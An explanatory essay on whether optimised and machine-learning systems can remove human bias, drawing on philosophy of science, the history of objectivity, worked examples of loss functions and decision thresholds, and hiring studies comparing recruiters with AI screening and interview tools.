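# Can optimising for objectivity remove human bias from designed systems?

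## The claim that optimisation removes bias, and the terms it uses

Employers, lenders, parole boards and city planners now make decisions partly with computer systems that search for the option with the best score. This kind of search is called optimisation. A designer specifies a quantity to maximise or minimise, and a procedure looks for the settings that achieve this. Machine learning is a form of optimisation in which the procedure adjusts a model until its predictions match past records as closely as possible. Because a procedure has no personal loyalties or dislikes, many people expect its decisions to be free of the prejudice, discrimination and class division found in human ones.

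Critics disputed this expectation long before machine learning became common. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had helped computerise the Bank of America in the 1950s, argued that computerised banking let large institutions entrench their hierarchies. In the 1970s and 1980s, the philosopher Langdon Winner argued against the idea that technology is a neutral tool.

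### Who makes the claim

Companies that sell recruitment software advertise that it "debiases" hiring, though Tech Brew (2023) noted that a Cambridge University paper had already questioned their claims. Members of the public often make the case more fully. In Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), a survey of US adults, respondents explained in their own words why they would accept or reject four kinds of automated decision. An 81-year-old man supported risk scores for parole because he thought people made these decisions subjectively, and wrote that many black men in prison would probably be eligible for release under more objective criteria. On lending, a 32-year-old woman said that a bad credit score may come from one rough patch, and that a wider look at a person's habits might help someone the score had misjudged.

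In architecture, Pisu and Carta's *Architectural AI* describes a strand of design automation that seeks "objectivity and extreme rationalisation" by reducing human behaviour to standard factors a computer can handle. City planners mostly promise precision, and fairness comes up as a worry. *Can AI Help Build Cities Better?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes planners using AI tools to lay out bicycle lanes in Amsterdam and revise zoning in Boston and Singapore. It also reports an MIT planning researcher's warning that a system trained on past data may give the wrong answer.

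The share of people who believe the claim depends on how the survey question is worded. In the 2018 survey, 40% of Americans thought computer programs could make decisions free from human bias, while 58% thought programs would always reflect their designers' biases. Half of those under 30 thought bias-free decisions were possible, compared with 34% of those aged 50 and over. Both answers concern bias that comes from designers, and neither covers the data, which matter at least as much.

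Newer polls lean the same way, but their questions are worded too differently to establish a trend. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens in the spring how far they trusted AI to make unbiased decisions. Of these, 32% said a great deal or a fair amount, and 56% said not much or not at all. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten of the 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026 would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

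### How an optimised system is made

A company that wants software to screen job applications begins by choosing a *target*, the recorded quantity that the system will predict. "Was hired" is convenient because the personnel files already contain it. "Did the job well for two years" is closer to what the company cares about, but it is recorded only for people the company hired.

The company then gathers past cases. Each has a *label*, the value of the target recorded for that case, which is 1 if the company hired the person and 0 if not. The company also chooses the inputs, such as years of experience, qualifications and the words in the résumé. Some inputs will be *proxies*, variables that stand in for others. A postcode can stand in for income or race even if nobody intended it to.

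Only now does the optimisation start. The model is a formula *f* with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters θ. From the inputs *x* of an applicant it computes a score between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure looks for the parameters that make the average error over the *n* past cases as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*yᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ*; θ))

Here *yᵢ* is the label of case *i*, and *L*, the loss, measures how far the score is from that label. With squared error, a score of 0.7 gives a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 for someone the company hired and 0.7² = 0.49 for someone it rejected. A low total means that the scores agree with the company's past decisions, whether or not those decisions were good.

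The company turns scores into decisions by setting a *threshold*, say 0.6. The software forwards everyone who scores above it to a hiring manager, who interviews some of them and hires a few. If the company refits the model next year, it uses those hires as new labels.

In architecture, the designer often writes the target directly and needs no past records. Software generates many candidate layouts, scores each one on measures such as daylight or walking distance, and varies the best of them to produce the next batch. Pisu and Carta report that the architects KPF used several algorithmic models, including optimisation for more than one objective, to decide the orientation, pedestrian flow and overall shape of One Vanderbilt, a skyscraper in New York. With several objectives there is usually no single best design. If one candidate has more light and another has shorter walks, somebody has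 to decide how much light is worth giving up for shorter walks.

For her 2018 graduation project at the Royal College of Art, the architect Hannah Rozenberg applied this way of working to bias itself. She built an online calculator that scores architectural terms in "gender units" (GU), where high scores are feminine and negative scores are masculine. urbanNext's *Building without Bias* explains the method behind it, word embedding, in which a program processes a large body of text, such as news articles, and links words by how they occur together. "Kitchen" ends up closer to "she" than to "he" because it appears with "she" more often. Dezeen's *Hannah Rozenberg develops online tool for designing architecture without gender bias* gives scores of 268 GU for "homemaker" and −185 GU for "club".

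Rozenberg then designed structures that come to zero, for St James's, a district of London known for its gentlemen's clubs. A small shelter adds up like this:

| Element | GU |
|---|---|
| 1 bench | −107 |
| 1 balustrade | 55 |
| 1 wall | −67 |
| 1 door | 3 |
| 2 windows | 76 |
| 1 canopy | 25 |
| 1 ramp | 37 |
| 1 ladder | −22 |
| **Total** | **0** |

The arithmetic is right, and it shows what a designer can and can't learn from an optimised score. The total measures how people write about benches and ramps, not who can use the shelter. The ramp contributes 37 units, but the formula doesn't account for the wheelchair user who needs it. For larger buildings, the formula multiplies the sum for the elements by the sum for the building type and requires a product of zero. Since the product is zero if either factor is, a gentlemen's club would pass if the scores for its doors and windows added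 up to zero, whatever the sum for its type.

Rozenberg started from the premise that automated tools amplify existing inequalities, and she asked whether spaces designed by algorithms would be free of hidden biases. She meant the project to expose the associations in the text as much as to correct them.

### The argument in four premises

Holders of the claim seldom spell out their reasoning. The philosopher Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, compresses the simplest form of it into two phrases: the algorithms are "just math" and the data "just facts". Written out in full, it has four premises:

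1. Unfair differences between people come from human discretion and prejudice.
2. An optimisation procedure has neither.
3. The data record facts.
4. If a procedure without prejudice works on facts, the solution that scores best is impartial.

From these it follows that a well-optimised system is free of bias.

Most of the argument's appeal comes from the second premise, which is close to true of the fitting step. Resentment and favouritism towards people of a shared background play no part in the minimisation above. But people chose the target, the cases, the inputs, the loss and the threshold, so they still exercise discretion, only earlier in the process.

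The third premise trades on an ambiguity. If a file shows that a firm rejected a woman in 1998, it records a fact, namely that the firm rejected her. Whether she would have done the job well is another matter, and the file is silent on it. Johnson thinks the simple view "seems obviously false" for a related reason: the data necessarily encode social patterns that were unjust to begin with. (Whether a system could be free of human values even in principle is a further question.)

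As for the first premise, a group can also fare worse because of unequal schooling or a badly chosen job requirement, even when nobody involved in the decision is prejudiced. The fourth premise is only as sound as the score, since "best" means best at the target that somebody specified.

### Eliminating bias, or only reducing it

The claim so far has been that optimisation *eliminates* bias. Many of its defenders make a weaker claim, that designed systems can be less biased than people. A 42-year-old man in the 2018 Pew survey granted that a parole program would have flaws but said that letting people decide was "far more flawed". David Moschella makes the same case in *AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?*, an essay for ITIF, a US technology-policy institute. He accepts that a system is only as objective as its dataset and that nobody can remove all bias, but argues that developers can test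 software for bias, by isolating criteria such as race or gender, and then repair it with better data, whereas human prejudice is hard to correct.

The comparative version drops the third premise and remains tenable. One counterexample refutes the strong version, but settling the comparative one requires measuring people and the system on the same cases, using the same definition of bias. The result also depends on which people are included in the comparison. An applicant who applies to ten managers with different prejudices has some chance of finding a fair one. If all ten managers use the same software, the applicant meets the same error ten times, even if the software is better than the average manager.

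Much of the public optimism about AI in hiring also rests on comparing it with humans. In Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), 47% of US adults said AI would do better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, and 15% said it would do worse. Of the 79% who saw racial or ethnic bias in hiring as a problem, 53% expected more use of AI to reduce the problem and 13% expected it to make the problem worse. Black adults who saw a problem were about twice as likely as others to expect AI to worsen it, though 47% of them expected an improvement.

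A firm can apply the same rule to every applicant and still be unfair, for example by rejecting everyone from a certain postcode. Pew found that lack of bias was the most common reason people gave for being willing to apply to an employer that used AI, but only 28% of them gave it. Tech Brew overstated this when it wrote that the "vast majority" of those in favour of the technology cited its lack of bias.

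### What "bias" means

People who argue over whether a system is biased are often using the word in different senses.

*Inductive bias* is the set of assumptions that a learning method needs in order to go beyond its data. Any finite record fits more than one rule. If the ten people a firm hired last year all had degrees and happened to have surnames from the first half of the alphabet, the record alone doesn't determine which of the two to look for next year. Choosing between them requires something more, such as a preference for simple rules or the designer's decision to leave surnames out. A system without any inductive bias would predict nothing. Johnson uses "bias" in this neutral sense.

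*Statistical bias* is systematic error. If a method estimates some true quantity *q*, its bias is the average of its estimates over many samples, minus *q*. An opinion poll that reaches too few young people is biased in this sense, and polling more people in the same way doesn't reduce the bias.

*Historical bias* is a pattern in the data left by past unequal treatment or unequal conditions. It can be present even when statistical bias is zero. Suppose a firm hired 40% of the men who applied and 20% of equally qualified women. A model whose scores average 0.4 for men and 0.2 for women is correct on average about the target "was hired", because it reproduces the firm's unequal hiring rates.

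*Discriminatory bias* is a difference in treatment or outcome between groups that is morally or legally wrong. US law separates *disparate treatment*, deciding differently because of a person's group, from *disparate impact*, where a rule that does not mention group still selects groups at substantially different rates. Rival definitions of fairness are attempts to specify which differences are wrong.

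The claim that optimisation removes bias is about discriminatory bias, but the evidence for it often concerns statistical bias, because developers routinely measure accuracy. The usual definitions do little to separate the two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts both "unjust" and "inaccurate" results as algorithmic bias if they follow lines such as race or gender, even though a model can be unjust without being inaccurate, as in the hiring example.

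### Where bias enters

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the standard account of how bias gets into computer systems, dividing it into three kinds by origin.

*Pre-existing bias* comes from social institutions and practices, and exists before the system does. According to Communications of the ACM, many US cities routed freeways through minority neighbourhoods in the 1960s. A planning model fitted to the resulting maps would associate such neighbourhoods with freeways.

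*Technical bias* arises from the constraints and choices of the design itself. A common case is a loss that counts every error equally when one group is small. For example, a procedure might choose between two rules using data on 900 past applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The first rule is wrong about 5% of group A and 40% of group B, which makes 45 + 40 = 85 errors. The second is wrong about 10% of each group, which makes 90 + 10 = 100. The procedure picks the first rule, whose error rate is eight times as high for group B as for group A. This can happen even if nobody is prejudiced and every label is correct.

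*Emergent bias* appears only once a system is in use. A job site might reorder its listings by the clicks they receive. Listings near the top get more clicks because of their position, the site feeds those clicks back into the model, and a small early difference between two groups of users grows. A check of the model at release would miss this bias because it has not yet developed. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) describes this kind of feedback in machine learning and argues that an account of bias must cover more than the data.

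## What objectivity means for an optimised system

People call automated decisions "objective" in several senses, and a system can be objective in one sense but not in another. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) calls present usage "hopelessly but interestingly confused", since the word can refer to reliable evidence, correct procedure or emotional detachment. Four meanings matter for software that screens job applications.

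*Consistency* means that the same input always gets the same output. A fitted model with a fixed threshold is consistent by construction. Hiring managers often aren't consistent, and neither is a chatbot that picks its words partly at random. Consistency doesn't make a rule fair, since an unfair rule can be perfectly consistent.

*Impersonality* means that nobody's discretion or self-interest affects the decision. An optimised system is impersonal when it scores, but people have already used their discretion in setting it up.

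*Accuracy* means that the predictions match what happens. Optimisation aims at this directly, but it can only achieve as much as the data and the subject allow, which may be little. *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (Manley, 2020) cites a study in which 160 teams of scientists tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. Although the teams had a rich, high-quality dataset, their best models did only slightly better than a linear formula with four variables.

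*Freedom from values* means that no moral, social or political judgement shapes the result. Optimisation does not achieve this, although philosophers disagree about exactly where values influence the process.

Calling something objective implies that we approve of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*. This makes it easy to confuse one meaning of the word with another. For example, a vendor may prove that its software treats identical applications identically, and a buyer may conclude that the software is fair.

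### Machines and rules as a cure for distrust

The hope that machines can produce impersonal results is older than computers. Daston and Galison trace it through scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books of fields such as anatomy and botany. Eighteenth-century atlas makers took pride in using their judgement to choose a typical or ideal specimen. By the later nineteenth century, their successors distrusted that judgement, because a scientist might draw what a favourite theory predicted. They turned to photographs and self-recording instruments, which offered the "freedom from will" that Daston and Galison call *mechanical objectivity*.

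Anatomical pictures could be inaccurate even when no illustrator had altered them. Rudolf Grashey, who published X-ray atlases in the early twentieth century, avoided artistic retouching wherever he could. But X-rays don't show some parts of the body, and they can contain marks that match nothing an anatomist would find. Doctors had to learn how the images differed from the actual anatomy before they could rely on them.

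In 1878 Francis Galton applied the mechanical method to criminals by exposing a single photographic plate to one portrait after another, so that the blended image would show the criminal type without any artist's bias. Fitting a model is similar, since it also combines past cases by a fixed rule. Galton took the category "criminal" as given. If prejudice had affected who counted as a criminal, it went into the composite too, and the camera's precision did not remove it.

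Impersonal methods were not always more accurate, and Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that they spread as a response to distrust. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants held that figures alone often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on professional judgement. Government regulators wanted standard categories instead, and the accountants largely gave way.

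The US Army Corps of Engineers had a similar experience. From 1936, the law required it to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could begin. Railways and electricity companies, which disliked competition from public canals and dams, challenged its figures, and the Corps had to spell out its methods. It also competed with the Bureau of Reclamation, an agency responsible for irrigation, to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice of agency depend on the balance of benefits between flood control and irrigation. Each agency calculated that balance by its own method and they got contradictory results, and the political fight lasted more than a decade.

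Both agencies had a method, so they argued over which method to use. The same dispute can arise with optimised systems, since two firms can score the same applicants without any discretion and rank them in opposite orders because they chose different targets. Porter also observes that economists gained influence through cost-benefit analysis because people assumed that its rules left economists no room for choice. Vendors of scoring software benefit from the same assumption.

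### Domingos and Gelman on biased formulas

Some defenders of automation argue that it is objective because it is mathematical. In *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote that learning algorithms are essentially formulas that "know nothing about race, gender or socioeconomic status", and that they can no more be racist than *y* = *ax* + *b* can. He granted that data and data scientists can be biased, but argued that "debiasing" an algorithm means adding a bias in favour of particular groups, which makes it worse at its job. A credit scorer, for example, might reject better-qualified applicants to accept equal numbers of women and men.

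The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in the blog post *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020) that if *x* is biased, then *ax* + *b* will be biased too. Suppose *x* is a supervisor's rating out of 10, and supervisors rate women one point too low. If *a* = 8 and *b* = 10, and a man and a woman both deserve a 7, the man scores 8 × 7 + 10 = 66 and the woman scores 8 × 6 + 10 = 58. The one-point bias in the ratings becomes an eight-point gap in the scores, even though the formula has no term for gender.

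If the firm knew that the error was exactly one point, it could add the point back before applying the formula. Astronomers used to make a similar correction. When they pressed a button to record a star crossing a wire, some were always a little early and others a little late. Each person's error was constant, so they could adjust the recorded times to match a standard observer's. Employers have no standard observer. Gelman accepts that people seldom know how large a bias is, but he thinks a correction can still reduce it. He also thinks Domingos is half right. A number can be biased in favour of a group in one setting and against it in another, so trying to remove the bias can make things worse.

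Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, consider what follows if "algorithms cannot be biased" is literally true. Many AI researchers also believe that people are algorithms, and Domingos himself has argued that the human brain runs a learning algorithm. If both beliefs are true, people cannot be biased, which is absurd. Bridewell and colleagues repair the argument by restricting it to general learning algorithms that have not yet been trained on any data. Such an algorithm has no social prejudices, and perhaps a newborn child has none either.

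The revised claim is plausible, but it offers little comfort to a job applicant, because the software that scores applications is a model already trained on the firm's records.

### Why the facts cannot settle a prediction

Domingos and Gelman argued about prejudice in the inputs. Johnson asks whether an algorithm could be free of values even in principle, if a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests built it. She starts from the ideal of deciding on "just the facts", which the philosopher Louise Antony calls *Dragnet objectivity*, after the television series whose detective had that catchphrase.

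The trouble with the ideal is that the facts in a file never settle a prediction on their own. Suppose a firm has employed three people, with one, two and three years' experience, and their performance ratings were 2, 4 and 6 out of 10. Here are two models of how the rating depends on years of experience, *x*:

| Years of experience (*x*) | Recorded rating | Model A: 2*x* | Model B: 2*x* − (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) |
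|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | none yet | 8 | 2 |

Both models match every record, so both have a loss of zero, and the loss can't be used to choose between them. If the firm recommends anyone with a predicted rating above 5, it would recommend an applicant with four years' experience using model A but not model B.

Many more models fit the three records. The formula 2*x* + *k*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) does so for any value of *k*, and its prediction at four years is 8 + 6*k*, which can be any number. A fourth record would fix *k*, but one could then add a term that also contains the factor (*x* − 4), and the prediction for an applicant with five years' experience could again be any number. Philosophers call this problem *underdetermination*.

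This is why a learner needs an inductive bias. Most people would pick model A because it is simpler. That is usually sensible, but it still relies on an assumption about the world that may be wrong. As Bridewell and colleagues point out, if the true relationship is a curve such as *y* = *x*², a straight line will be inaccurate however much data the firm collects.

Johnson traces the difficulty to David Hume. Induction works only if the world continues to behave in certain ways, and arguing that it will because it always has uses induction to justify induction. The assumption that the future will be like the past is also too vague to guide a prediction, since two things can be alike in many ways. In a footnote, Johnson adds that, on a blunt analysis, this assumption explains all algorithmic bias, because an algorithm built on it will predict that past injustice will continue.

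A learner needs assumptions, but it takes a further argument to show that these include moral or political values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *cognitive values*, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, from *contextual values*, such as justice and equality. Philosophers mostly regard cognitive values as harmless because they take them to be signs that a theory is true. The *value-free ideal* asks scientists to minimise the influence of contextual values when they gather evidence and assess theories. An engineer who followed it could prefer a model because it was simple, but not because it suited the firm's politics.

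Following the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson then denies that anyone can cleanly separate the two kinds of value. Her example is Ambien, a sleeping pill that the US drug regulator approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between them. Twenty years later, research on driving found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should. One dose for everybody is the simpler theory. According to Johnson, it seemed adequate because researchers treated the male body as the standard, so the preference for simplicity also introduced a social hierarchy.

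This is the weakest step in the argument. The Ambien mistake was also a false belief about metabolism, and a better trial could have corrected it without appealing to politics. In *Values in Machine Learning*, a December 2025 reply to Johnson, Sterkenburg objects more generally that a designer's assumptions may simply express what the designer believes about the subject. If those assumptions have no ultimate justification, it doesn't follow that social values must supply one, because that would require solving Hume's problem, which social values don't do.

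Sterkenburg has nevertheless moved towards Johnson's conclusion. In *Values in machine learning* (2024), an earlier version of the reply, Sterkenburg held that underdetermination does not warrant the general claim that algorithms are value-laden. In the later draft, Sterkenburg still finds some of the arguments "too quick", but accepts that engineers inevitably make other judgements when they put their assumptions into practice. One example is a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits. Its makers trained it on zip codes from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York, so they had to judge that this mail was representative enough. They noted that the network failed on handwriting styles missing from the training set.

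### How much evidence is enough

Johnson's other argument is harder to resist, and it does not depend on separating two kinds of value. It draws on the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 point that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Johnson's version of Rudner's example, a manufacturer should demand more confidence in a seat-belt buckle than in a trouser-belt buckle. Philosophers call the chance of accepting something false *inductive risk*.

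The same applies to a program that recognises human shapes. Johnson says 75% accuracy would be inconvenient but acceptable if the program switches on the lights in an office. In a self-driving car that has to avoid pedestrians, accuracy should be close to perfect.

We can state the argument exactly for a system that turns probabilities into decisions. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant would do the job well. A false positive is recommending someone who would do it badly, with cost *c*_FP. A false negative is passing over someone who would do it well, with cost *c*_FN. Assume correct decisions have zero cost.

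- Recommending the applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP.
- Passing over the applicant is a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × *c*_FN.

Recommending is the cheaper option when (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP < *p* × *c*_FN. Adding *p* × *c*_FP to both sides gives *c*_FP < *p* × (*c*_FP + *c*_FN), so the software should recommend the applicant when

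*p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

If missing a good applicant is as serious as recommending a bad one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If it is four times as serious, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The system would reject an applicant with a 0.3 probability of being good in the first case and recommend the same applicant in the second, on the same evidence.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the relative harm of the two errors that a threshold implies. The firm in the earlier hiring example set its threshold at 0.6. If its scores are sound probabilities, that threshold is right only when a bad recommendation does 1.5 times as much harm as a missed good applicant, since 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6. The firm may never have considered this ratio, but its choice of threshold implies it.

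Data cannot determine how much weight a firm should give to hiring a bad candidate relative to rejecting a good one (a false negative). Records might show what the firm spent on replacing a bad hire. But much of the harm from a false negative falls on the rejected applicant, and how much the firm should count that harm is a moral question. Giving the two errors equal weight is also a moral judgement.

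Manley describes a case in which designers made the choice openly. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, and the University of Cambridge developed a tool that gives more weight to "dangerous errors" than to "cautious errors". A dangerous error is granting bail to someone who then violently reoffends, and a cautious error is refusing it to someone who would not have reoffended. The model makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. This ratio also depends on how the probabilities are spread across the cases, so it does not mean that the designers considered a dangerous error twice as bad as a cautious one. Manley recommends that designers state and justify such weights, even when the weights are equal.

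### Keeping values out of the probabilities

One can accept this and still try to keep values out of the model. In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them, and should leave the decisions to other people. Applied to machine learning, this gives a restricted version of the value-free ideal. People choose the target and the threshold, where values are unavoidable, and the model's estimate of *p* depends only on the evidence.

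Johnson describes how this defence might apply to COMPAS, a program that estimates for US judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In its maker's guide, the assessment is the first of five steps, and practitioners carry out the rest, such as interpreting the results and planning what to do. A judge might use the same score to decide on bail or to decide who should get help to avoid reoffending. A mistake has different consequences in each case, so it makes some sense to attribute them to the judge's decision and not to the score.

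This arrangement also lets two managers who disagree about how bad it is to miss a good applicant use the same probabilities and argue only about the threshold. Sterkenburg similarly treats the loss function as part of stating the problem, which comes before the question of how to generalise from the data. But he does not claim that any stage is neutral, and he thinks this clean separation becomes hard to maintain in real systems.

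Johnson's reply begins with Rudner, who had foreseen the defence. Rudner argued that assigning a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this is the right degree of confidence, and that hypothesis might be wrong too. Defenders of the ideal answer that a probability only reflects a degree of confidence, so assigning one doesn't involve accepting a hypothesis that could be wrong. Johnson allows that a computer might come closer than a human scientist to reporting pure probabilities, and leaves the question open.

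Johnson's main objection is that the restricted ideal would rule out most uses of these systems. Software that rejects applicants or classifies images makes decisions, and decisions need thresholds. She also cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings, so even a system that only reports a score may end up deciding the case.

Values can also get into the data before anyone computes a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case study by the philosopher Heather Douglas of experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts often disagreed about whether a tissue sample was benign or cancerous, and whoever classified a borderline sample had to weigh the danger of underestimating the risk against the harm of a false alarm. The labels in a hiring dataset can depend on a similar judgement. A manager who records whether each employee "did the job well" must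 decide what counts as doing it well, and the model then estimates the probability that someone will meet that standard.

A value-free probability is therefore conditional at best: given this target, these labels and these assumptions, the applicant's chance is 0.3. That is still useful, because people who disagree with the result know which choices to dispute. Raicu's *On Biased Humans and Algorithms* quotes a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan that describes automation as an opportunity, because it requires people to state formally what they want a decision to achieve. A manager who hires by instinct also trades bad hires against missed good ones, but nobody can look up the ratio. With software, people can look it up if the designers chose the threshold deliberately instead of leaving it at a default of 0.5.

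## Human bias and how much of it automation removes

Whether designed systems are less biased than people depends on how biased people are. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters measured bias in hiring by sending more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, and in each pair one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications can't explain a difference in how employers responded.

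Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25% to about 23%. Earlier experiments usually found larger proportional gaps, perhaps because very large companies discriminate less than most.

Bias varied widely among the companies. The 20% with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) later graded 97 of the employers by name in *A Discrimination Report Card*. How much bias automation can remove therefore depends on which employer adopts it, since software can only match the recruiters or do worse at a company with no gap.

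The experiment recorded how companies responded, but not whether a recruiter or a program made the decision. The gaps varied little between the outside firms that run companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between companies. That comparison would not reveal an algorithm that disadvantaged Black applicants everywhere. The researchers also found much smaller gaps at companies where the callbacks came from the same phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting. This is only a correlation, but if centralisation is the cause, a company can reduce bias by limiting local managers' discretion, whether or not it automates decisions.

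### Recruiters and software judge the same interviews

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared recruiters with software using three real technology jobs in the United States that drew 3,296 applications. The analysis covers the 1,019 applicants who completed a recorded interview, in which they answered five set questions with no interviewer present. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored every interview using the same criteria. The researchers then worked out who would have been shortlisted under each set of scores.

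| | All 1,019 applicants | Recruiters' top 25% | AI tool's top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 52% |
| Under-represented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% |

The tool's shortlist had almost 15 percentage points more women than the recruiters' and 7 points more minority applicants (mostly Black and Hispanic). The differences were larger among the top 10%, but that comparison is unreliable. The recruiters gave so many tied scores that their top 10% and top 25% had the same cut-off, so the comparison is between the tool's top 10% and the recruiters' top 25%.

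A shortlist with more women on it isn't necessarily less biased. The recruiters' list was closer to the make-up of the applicants than the tool's was. Which list is fairer depends on whether the women gave better interviews, and nobody has an independent measure of that.

Avery and colleagues instead looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later and found roughly 80% of them. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the same difference in recruiters' scores. Among applicants who had been unemployed, those with a higher AI score were 7.9 points more likely to have found work, while the recruiters' scores made no clear difference. This agrees with simulations by Li, Raymond and Bergman, in which résumé-screening algorithms picked candidates with better hiring prospects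 than those recruiters had picked.

Although the AI predicted twice as well as the recruiters, both predicted poorly. The AI scores accounted for 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role, and the recruiters' scores for 0.6%. When the researchers put both scores in one model, the difference between them was significant only at the 10% level for this outcome. Finding a new job is also weak evidence of how well someone does it. Over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so some later employers may have relied on the same tool. If they did, the tool's scores partly predicted its own later scores.

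The follow-up doesn't settle whether women deserved their higher scores either. The researchers found that the AI scores were about as predictive for women as for men, meaning that a higher score predicted a similar improvement in prospects for both. To settle the question, one would need to know whether a man and a woman with the same score had the same prospects, which this finding doesn't show.

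### Consistency and bias

Avery and colleagues attribute the recruiters' weaker predictions to three habits, one of which was that their scores drifted over the day. Each recruiter scored about 250 interviews in random order over 15 days, so any pattern by time of day has to come from the recruiter. Scores were low in the late morning, then rose around midday and again in the evening. Scores from late in the day also predicted new jobs less well.

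Another was anchoring, which means letting a first impression influence later judgements. The recruiters' score for the first answer had a correlation above 0.80 with their score for each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI tool. A high correlation is not a fault in itself, because good applicants may answer every question well. But adding the recruiters' scores for the other four answers barely improved the prediction of who would find a new job, whereas each extra score from the AI tool improved it.

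The recruiters also put nearly half of their scores between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, which made it hard to tell applicants apart. Those who used more of the scale predicted better, though with only four recruiters this is weak evidence. When all four scored the same 100 interviews, the correlation between their scores was 0.66, whereas a fitted model would give the same interview the same score every time.

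None of these habits is aimed at a particular group. A recruiter who scores harshly at eleven in the morning does so whether the next candidate is a man or a woman. Inconsistency is unfair to individuals and makes predictions worse, but it doesn't obviously explain why the recruiters shortlisted fewer women.

A simple model separates the two problems. Write a rater's score as

*r* = *q* + *b* + *e*

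where *q* is the true quality of the interview, *b* is an error that all raters share, and *e* is the rater's own error, which averages zero and has variance σ². The average squared error is then *b*² + σ². Suppose that raters all score women 0.3 points too low, and that their own errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. For women, the average squared error is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45.

A model fitted to thousands of such ratings learns, at best, the average rating, *q* + *b*, because the individual errors cancel out. This consistency reduces the squared error by 80%, to 0.09, but women still score 0.3 points too low, just as they did in the original ratings.

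The commercial tool's makers trained it on expert ratings of more than 125,000 interviews, with two or three people rating each one. It could therefore have learned any prejudice those experts shared, yet it scored women higher than the four recruiters did. The experts may have been less prejudiced than the recruiters, or the tool may err in women's favour.

The tool read only a transcript, while the recruiters watched or listened to the applicants and could usually tell their sex. The study has no group of recruiters who read transcripts, so it can't separate the effect of using software from the effect of hiding faces and voices.

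### Software that advises or interviews while people decide

An earlier pair of experiments comes closer to separating those effects. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, had technology employers rate applicants for a web developer job. Some evaluators saw names that revealed the applicants' sex and others did not. Some also received a score from an AI tool. The evaluators made the final assessment in every case.

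Evaluators who saw names but no AI score rated women substantially lower than men. The gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names, and also when evaluators saw the names together with the AI scores. So the scores reduced human bias, but hiding the names worked as well without AI. The result depends on this tool's scores, and a tool that rated women lower might have helped less or done harm. The researchers calculated that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women before it led to less diversity than hiring without AI.

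In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) automated job interviews but left the hiring decisions to people. They worked with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines and received about 70,000 applications during the experiment. They randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. A human recruiter reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test before deciding.

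The firm made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter. Applicants assigned to the AI were also more likely to start work and still be there a month later, so the recruiters had not simply become more lenient towards weaker candidates. The AI interviews were more thorough, with half covering at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. In a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) credit the improvement to the consistency of the AI interviews, since differences between interviewers otherwise make applicants harder to compare.

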